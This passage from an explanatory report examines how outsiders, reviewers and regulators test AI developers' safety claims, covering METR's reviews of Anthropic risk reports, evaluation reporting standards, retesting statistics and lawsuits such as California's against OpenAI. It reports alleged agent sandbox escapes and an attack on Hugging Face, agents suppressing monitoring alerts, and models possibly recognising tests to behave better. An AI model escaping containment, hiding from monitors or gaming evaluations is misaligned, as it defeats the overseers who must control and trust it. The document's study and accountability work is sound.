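Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. The reports from OpenAI's pilots can provide evidence on access, resources and influence if they include more than a conclusion.

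The most useful result to report would be a comparison of METR's findings with what OpenAI already knew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's staff know of 40 faults in a training run, and that METR, without seeing their list, finds 20 faults, 10 of which are on it. METR has found a quarter of the faults the staff knew about. If it also found about a quarter of all the faults, there are about 80 in total, of which the two teams together have found 50. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If both teams overlook the same kinds of fault, the true total is higher. For the method to work, METR must also search before it reads OpenAI's monitoring records, since a team that starts from the records will mostly find what is already in them.

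If the outsiders and the staff found largely the same faults, that would support those who think internal teams know the system best. If the outsiders found many serious faults that the staff had missed, the case for bringing them in would be much stronger. The reports should then include which kind of access led to each discovery, because a fault that METR could have found through the public interface would not justify embedding outsiders.

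It is harder to interpret a report that finds nothing. To help with this, OpenAI could borrow from the auditing game and let a separate team plant ten known faults in a test copy of a model and its records, then publish how many each assessor found. A report of no subversion would mean much more from a team that had found nine of the ten faults than from one that had found two. OpenAI could also give one team the training records and another only the model, which would repeat the 2025 experiment on a real company's systems.

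Readers will also want to see at least one finding that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private, and what the company did about it. The summer exercise on monitoring came close to providing this, but METR and Redwood published only a broad summary of their 61-page report and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A follow-up report that tested the fixes would show whether the company acts on outside findings.

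None of the pilots can show who should pay. OpenAI chose all four assessors, and the two whose payment terms are clear take no fee, so there is nothing to compare them with. Testing this would mean following Duflo and colleagues by assigning some assessors independently, letting developers choose the others, and having a separate team check both sets of reports.

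## How can an outsider challenge a published safety claim?

Most people who doubt a developer's safety claim have only the published documents and the public product. With these they can often show that the argument for the claim is weak, and sometimes that the claim is false. A claim can still be true when the argument for it is weak. Outsiders with more access, such as the six METR employees now working inside Anthropic, can also check things that everyone else has to take on trust.

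### Tracing one claim through the documents

The easiest way to challenge a safety claim is to check its reasoning step by step. A reader starts with the test result, finds the threshold the developer compared it with, looks for the safeguards that threshold requires, and asks whether all this supports the final judgement of risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's summary of the answers: "None of the participants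 believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

The model's system card gives more detail. Three of the 16 had first answered that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible, according to the passages quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic went back to those five and wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. That may be true, but a reader who compared the two documents would have learned that the reported "none" was nearly a third before Anthropic followed up.

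Even if the final answers are right, an AI below the threshold could still pose the risk that the threshold is meant to guard against. An AI that cannot replace a researcher might still do all the engineering and run all the experiments while people choose the direction. METR pointed out that this could speed up AI progress dramatically and create the same dangers. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for the automation of other sciences. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted to see an argument for it.

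This part of the report omits the step about safeguards. Anthropic argued that the model lacked the ability and considered that enough for the time being. If Anthropic was wrong about the ability, this part gave readers no other reason to think the risk was low.

METR found two other faults only because Anthropic gave it non-public material. First, the lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the survey would have looked unanimous. Second, one of the five employees whom Anthropic questioned again never directly answered, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

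Tracing a claim to its published evidence can show that the conclusion goes further than the evidence, but it cannot reveal what the developer has left out or doesn't know. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's next report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and changed an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. Readers of the earlier report could not have found the gap, because Anthropic had not noticed it yet.

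### Checking what the developer left out

A reader can trace a claim only if the developer has published each step. Reporting standards list what a report should include, which makes omissions easier to spot.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist for reporting an evaluation's circumstances as well as its methods. They say evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions, admit limitations, and supply six kinds of information. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. A report got 0 for leaving an item out, 1 for covering it minimally and 2 for covering it fully.

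| What an audit card should contain | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated, for what purpose, and when the result will go out of date | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| What access, time, computing power and money they had | 0.35 |
| Who chose them, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
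| Who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected | 1.10 |

The reports described the tests reasonably well but gave very little information about the evaluators' independence, which the bank would particularly want to know about. Only three of the 20 included anything on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those three mostly discussed the people who supplied human scores for comparison. No report stated what would make its results obsolete.

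Audit cards give credit for disclosure rather than good practice, so an evaluator who admits that nobody reviewed the work, and explains why, gets full marks for that item. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers would still have trouble verifying what evaluators disclose.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a narrower and more technical standard for reports on benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how its makers built and graded it, how the testers drew out the model's ability, how the model scored, what the score should be compared with, and how the developer interpreted it. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. For instance, a developer earns half a point for stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point,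 it must also give the range of scores that would count as such evidence, briefly justify that range, and state whether it chose the range before running the test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM, which they had helped write, to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of their time. Including criteria that were only partly met, OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

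Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of other Gemini models, so the results looked like moderate progress. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

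None of the three reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete account of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for anyone challenging a claim, because a developer that never says what would prove it wrong can explain away almost any result.

Three reports from 2025 are a small and ageing sample, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a developer could score well by thoroughly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

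### Repeating the test

Anyone with an ordinary account can send the developer's published questions to the public product, or write similar ones if the developer hasn't released them. If the results are very different from the developer's, the claim may be wrong, but the outsider first has to rule out several other explanations.

The released product may differ from the system the developer tested. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, reports that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. Even when the versions match, a company can later update the product or add filters, so an outsider should note the exact version, the settings and the date.

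Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the questions and answers 80% of the others correctly. Its score is 32% if refusals count as wrong and 80% if they are left out, but the 80% is a fair estimate of its ability only if the refused questions were no harder than the rest.

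The format of a test can hide a difference too. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model must pick all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. The retest undermined the impression that o3 was no better at virology than o1, though it did not show that OpenAI had misreported its result.

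An outsider's contrary result can also be due to chance. Suppose a developer whose own test found no harmful answers claims that fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests get one, and an outsider sends 300 and gets three harmful answers. This is weak evidence against the claim, because at a true rate of exactly 1 in 100, three or more would turn up about 58% of the time. The outsider would need at least seven to reject the claim at the usual 5% level. If the developer had claimed that the model *never* gives a harmful answer, one would be enough.

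Raw differences in safety scores can be misleading, as OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant shows. The model scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on both sexual content (0.806, down from 0.857) and hate (0.827, down from 0.904), yet OpenAI marked only the fall on sexual content, the smaller of the two, as statistically significant. It used McNemar's test, which looks only at requests that one model handled well and the other badly, and checks whether they favour one model more than chance would explain.

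For example, suppose two versions of a model differ on 16 of 300 requests, and the new one does worse on 12 of those and better on 4. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7.7% of the time. If the outsider sends 600 requests and the split is 24 to 8, the figure drops to 0.7%. The rates are the same, but the larger test gives much better evidence that the new version is worse.

OpenAI also merged its "harassment" and "hate" tests into one for this card and renamed its "violence" test "gore". The hate scores in this card and older cards can't be read as a trend because they come from different tests.

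### Reporting a flaw without being punished for it

Testing a safeguard usually means sending requests that the developer's terms of use forbid. The developer could close a researcher's account or threaten to sue, which may deter the people who would find flaws.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for researchers who test AI systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Developers would promise not to take legal action against these researchers or suspend their accounts. Because people seeking dangerous information might claim to be researchers, the proposal makes protection depend on how people behave and suggests that independent bodies could help decide whose accounts to protect. However, a company's promise cannot bind a prosecutor or another company.

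Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. In a 2025 follow-up, Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a central body to pass on reports of flaws that affect several developers. The last idea is sensible because a request that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

Outsiders who find a flaw usually delay publishing it so that the developer can fix it first. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. A fixed deadline protects users for a while and prevents the company from postponing publication indefinitely.

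A flaw report can refute a claim that a system never does something, provided somebody else can reproduce the result. It is weaker evidence against a claimed rate, because researchers tend to report the attempts that produced the flaw. A useful report includes the number of attempts as well as the system's version and settings. Two harmful answers in 20 attempts would be strong evidence against a claimed rate of 1 in 100 if those attempts resembled normal use. Without the number of attempts, the same two answers would show only that the flaw exists.

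### Asking a competitor

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results in August. They relaxed some of the safeguards around the models, so the results reflect the models more than the finished products.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It reported that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Every model from either company except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found that they were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered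 more and made more mistakes.

A competitor has the expertise, the computing power and a motive to find faults. Anthropic's praise for o3 is more convincing than the same praise from OpenAI would have been. Each company's tests were also new to the other's engineers, so training towards a familiar test was less of a problem. But both companies gain if the public thinks the industry can check itself. A developer may also know better how to get good results from its own models, so differences between the two companies' models could partly reflect how the testers used them.

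The exercise covered models already on sale and required both companies' agreement. It could expose a fault in a released model but could not test claims about the companies' internal systems or procedures.

### Reviewing the developer's private evidence

Some claims rest on evidence that no user or competitor can see. Anthropic has let METR examine unpublished material behind several of its risk reports and publish a review of their arguments. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible.

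| Review | What METR accepted | What METR disputed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The risk was low, and Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks | How confidently Anthropic could rule out hidden motives, or tests distorted because the model recognised them | Anthropic corrected its account of training and published more about how the models differed |
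| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The risk was very low but not negligible, and Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals | Whether those tests would have detected such goals, and whether a staff survey could show the limits of the model's abilities | METR withdrew two significant and six minor objections after Anthropic revised the report |
| May 2026: automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | The risk was very low | Whether Anthropic's survey and argument could establish this | METR expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey |

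METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could make that reasoning less honest. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Without METR's question, Anthropic might well have published the mistake, and readers could not have detected it.

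Anthropic answered many of METR's other objections. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR had also hoped to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but it managed to speak to only one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers.

In March 2026, METR questioned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. The model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave better in them, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed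 faults in the company's other experiments.

A good challenge can lead a company to improve its argument, as the two significant objections that METR withdrew show. The first was that Anthropic's argument considered only one stage of training as a source of bad goals. The second was that the company should state more clearly, preferably in a form that a test could disprove, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. But in its review of the revised version, METR (2026) still objected to the statement that "0 of 16" employees thought the model could become a replacement researcher, because five of them had changed their answers only after the company followed up.

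By May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but was more critical of the argument for it. METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

When METR accepted the March conclusion, it also relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That evidence did not exist on the day Anthropic released the model, so anyone deciding that day whether to rely on Anthropic's claims would have had only the weaker argument.

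METR agreed with the main conclusion all three times, but outsiders cannot know whether a review that disagreed would have been published, because Anthropic chose to commission the reviews and in 2026 could have vetoed their publication. A report can also come out before any external review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that when Anthropic published its August 2026 report, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review but had not used it. METR later reviewed two sections of that report.

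OpenAI invited outside criticism before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, in August 2025. It could not rely on safeguards that a user could remove, so it trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity and measured the result. METR and several other outside reviewers assessed this method. By OpenAI's count, they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that they considered most urgent. It added a biology test that the model could not have seen in training, replaced an outdated virology test, and stated its assumptions about attackers' resources more clearly. Because the reviewers commented before release, OpenAI could improve its tests as well as its written argument.

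### Proving that a score is genuine

METR still had to trust that Anthropic's documents were genuine. Cryptography could reduce the need for such trust. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the weights. It then runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint gave the reported answers to the test questions. An outsider can check the proof quickly. If it is a "zero-knowledge" proof, they learn nothing about the weights except that the model gave those answers.

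Producing the proof takes most of the computation. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per answer, the test of 300 requests would take about three days for a model of that size, and leading models are probably much larger. A developer might manage this for a small, especially important test, but not for the millions of requests needed to rule out very rare failures.

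Secure hardware takes much less computation because the model runs at close to its normal speed. A protected chip records which model and test program it loaded, then signs the record with a key that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to extract. A sealed environment like the one in Google's double-blind pilot can certify a score this way. But outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people guarding the machine. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract signing keys from some widely used processors, and a developer testing its own model may well have that access.

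Either method could expose a developer that reported a false score or tested a different model from the one it named. To show that the bank receives the same model, the developer would also have to prove or certify the answers it serves to customers, or at least a random sample of them.

Neither method can show that the test was good. The developer could prove that the model scored 300 out of 300, but the score would still be poor evidence of safety if the requests were near-copies of one another or the grader was faulty. The developer could also test ten versions and publish a proof only for the best, unless it had to register every attempt in advance. A proof shows whether the developer reported the result truthfully, so critics can concentrate on what the result means.

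### What developers can reasonably withhold

Outsiders could challenge claims more easily if developers published everything, but publishing some tests would be dangerous. A detailed question about a pathogen, with its answer, might help somebody make a weapon. Descriptions of how testers elicited a model's capabilities could teach attackers to do the same. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which would make those models' scores unreliable.

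McCaslin and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers would publish at least one sample question for each test, with the dangerous parts blacked out, and show sensitive details to an independent body such as a government institute. That body would then add a statement about what it had seen to the developer's report. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one question carries far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test.

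This would work well for sample questions, which need only show how hard the test is and what sort of knowledge it measures. Elicitation is more difficult, because the details critics most need may also help an attacker or a competitor. Readers would have to trust the independent body's judgement that the testers had tried hard enough.

However, the danger of publishing hazardous details is a weak reason for most of the other gaps. Published papers already contained the expert scores missing from Google DeepMind's report. A developer can also state how many questions it asked, which version it tested and what result would have changed its conclusion without revealing how to make a weapon.

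## What do regulators and courts do with evaluation results?

Regulators and courts can force a developer to respond to a flaw in its safety claims, whereas the developer can ignore a bank or researcher that publishes one. They may treat a test result as triggering a duty, such as adding safeguards, or as evidence that a company has followed a rule. They can also use it to prove that a company misled the public. Misleading claims have produced the clearest cases so far, because consumer-protection laws much older than AI cover them.

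### Two accuracy claims that regulators challenged

Workado, a US company, sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing and advertised it as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, accused the company of misleading its customers. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), testing showed that the tool's model was right only about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text. The agency alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the model to classify only academic writing, but its customers submitted marketing copy.

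A claim as definite as 98% is easy to refute. If the tool were that accurate, the chance of its getting five or more of 20 texts wrong would be about 1 in 26,000, so even a tiny test could have exposed the problem. The law also let the agency allege either that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had no reliable evidence for it when it made it. A company can therefore break the law by making claims about a product it has never properly tested, even if nobody proves that the product fails.

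Workado settled, so no judge weighed the evidence. The FTC announced that its commissioners had approved the final order by three votes to none. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the approval to 28 August 2025. Workado may now advertise how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence. The terms proposed in April also required it to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The published terms include no fine for the original claim, but the FTC says each breach of a final order can cost up to $53,088. There is still no agreed standard for what counts as reliable evidence of an AI system's performance. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to include information about how the company trained and tested the model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

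A year earlier, Texas had challenged an accuracy claim by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records and drafting clinical notes. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the company's figures "likely inaccurate", Healthcare Dive reported, and announced a settlement in September 2024 (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

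Neither Pieces nor Texas published a measured rate to compare with the advertised one, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its figure. The Texas law against deceptive trade practices allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, 2024), but Pieces said that its agreement was not a financial settlement. The company must clearly disclose what its figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

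Disclosing what the error rate means is important because "1 in 100,000" could refer to notes, sentences or individual facts, and somebody has to decide which errors are severe. If the rate is per note, the company would need experts to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors to support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. A critic could cast serious doubt on the claim by finding even one severe error in a random sample of 1,000 notes, because the chance of that would be only about 1% if the claim were true. Requiring companies to have evidence before they advertise puts the more expensive testing on the company that chose the number.

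### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and a series of similar incidents. Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The disputed statements concern how OpenAI tests its models, whereas the Workado and Pieces cases concerned claims about how accurately a product works.

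The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public several misleading assurances. The allegation about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

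| Assurance, as California describes it | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources |
| The sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage | Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents over 80 times during testing |
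| OpenAI had robust monitoring of its models | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later, and had not put in place the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for |

California relies on two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair and fraudulent business practices. When the state sues, a statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend it to. The public nuisance claim depends on the danger OpenAI created, not on what it said, so California could win on that claim without proving deception.

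The plaintiff wants a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, the profits from the alleged practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, which for a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. Unless the court counts violations per person, the order would matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

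OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

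The first part of that reply has some support. Johnson (2026) reports for NPR, in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their systems broke into places they should not have, and that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. If the whole industry has the same problem, a court may find it harder to call OpenAI unusually careless. But other companies' incidents don't affect whether OpenAI's own assurances were true.

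The wording of those assurances may be a greater difficulty for the state. Anyone can compare 98% with 53%, but a company that promised "robust" monitoring can argue that it was expressing an opinion. The claim that sandboxes would contain the models is more definite, and an escape is strong evidence against it. The written procedures in the Preparedness Framework are also specific enough to suit legal remedies, because a court can check whether OpenAI carried them out.

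No court has ruled on any of these allegations, which the state makes "based on information and belief". Six days after the filing, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported only that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter. There was no report by then that OpenAI had formally answered in court.

Whoever wins, the case shows that a developer's own findings can be used as evidence against it. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report a month later on how much harder it is to supervise more capable models. This gives cautious lawyers another reason to advise companies to say less. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to keep its September promise to err on the side of transparency about such incidents.

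Unlike a bank or outside evaluator, the state can issue a subpoena when a developer doesn't disclose information. Bonta served one on OpenAI on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, but withheld details of the full set of incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A court could order it to hand over more, but for now California has much less information than METR's researchers saw by invitation.

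### When a result triggers a duty

Lawmakers can also attach legal consequences to evaluation results in advance. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) does this indirectly by requiring the largest developers, since January 2026, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers choose their own thresholds and responses, but once they have published them, failing to act on a result can break the law.

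The first public dispute came within weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, a coding model that it had decided to treat as highly capable in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had launched the model without keeping to its own safety commitments. This was a private group's accusation and not a finding by the state, but it shows that such a group could now accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, when a year earlier it could only have accused the company of breaking a promise.

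A developer that calls a borderline model dangerous takes on extra work under a voluntary policy, and under SB 53 it also takes on legal risk, because the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if the safeguards fall short. That gives the developer a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably or to write vaguer thresholds next time. SB 53 partly guards against this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exception, which may be one reason the title page of the complaint against OpenAI cites that older law and not SB 53.

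The European Union's AI Act bases its testing requirements on a threshold that leaves developers less room for interpretation. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if the computing used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add models below that figure. Training computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows it before running any safety tests. The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

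### Using evaluations to show compliance

The AI Act is vague about what a good evaluation looks like, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals. A developer that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act. Developers that have not signed, such as Meta, have to show compliance in some other way.

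For the most advanced models, the procedure begins with at least four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer describes how each could cause harm, tests the model with methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the estimates with limits it set beforehand and should release the model only if every risk falls within them. It then explains the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office.

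Developers must also bring in independent external evaluators unless they cannot find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. The second exception will mostly help companies whose new model closely resembles their last one, since the comparison requires detailed knowledge of both models. It avoids needless repeat testing, but the company arguing that the models are similarly safe has an interest in skipping the outside evaluation.

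The Code therefore fixes the order of the steps much more firmly than the standard for passing. A developer decides how much risk is acceptable but cannot change that limit after seeing the result. Customers also learn less than the regulator does, because the developer has to publish a summary of its report only if the model may be riskier than comparable ones already on the European market, and only as far as necessary to deal with the risk. So the bank might have to take the developer's word about a model even if the AI Office has excellent evidence about it.

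In the United States, states have moved first:

| Law | What the developer must assess | Who does it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risks of the most advanced general-purpose models | The developer and, under the Code, independent evaluators, with two exceptions | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, under the developer's own framework | The developer, which must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators | 1 January 2026 |
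| New York's RAISE Act | Similar risks, also under the developer's own framework | The developer | 1 January 2027 |

Neither state law requires an outside audit. New York's adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents and higher penalties, up to $3 million, for repeat violations.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed rules for AI auditors. AB 1405 would require them to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

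Congress has not settled the matter nationally. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have had the Department of Energy run a compulsory testing programme. Reuters reported in mid-November 2026 that legislators were still debating AI regulation, and that some proposed requiring independent security audits for the most powerful models.

The federal commitment is an accord that President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*. NPR notes that the accord is nonbinding, so a company would not break the law merely by failing to appoint an auditor, but it might by falsely telling customers that it had appointed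 one. The Workado case and the California suit both rest on the same principle, that even a voluntary claim must be truthful.

### New York City's experiment with compulsory audits

Hiring provides the best test of whether compulsory AI audits work. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about their use of such a tool.

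For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, searching as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The study could not establish whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters can overrule the software may decide that its tool is outside the law, and it doesn't have to publish or defend that decision. An employer that posts no audit might use no such tool, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might be ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot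 tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

Employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them could also skew which audits are published. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the 0.8 that US employment lawyers often use as a warning sign. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a strong reason to decide that the law did not cover them. If they did, the published audits would look good however biased hiring software was in general.

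The students may have missed some reports, but a report they could not find would be of little use to a job applicant either. The study covers a hiring discrimination law, for which auditors at least have an agreed formula, so it cannot show how audits of frontier models would turn out. It is still strong evidence that the public can learn very little from a legal requirement to publish audits.

Weak enforcement probably made things worse. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same 32. Fines start at $500 or less, and almost any audit would cost more.

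### Do audit duties produce paperwork, or protect the company?

Critics of compulsory audits fear that companies will learn to produce the required documents without making their systems safer. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar pattern in American employment law. After the civil rights laws of the 1960s, employers adopted anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, and judges gradually came to treat having these procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Courts could similarly give an AI developer credit for running many evaluations, even if the tests were poor.

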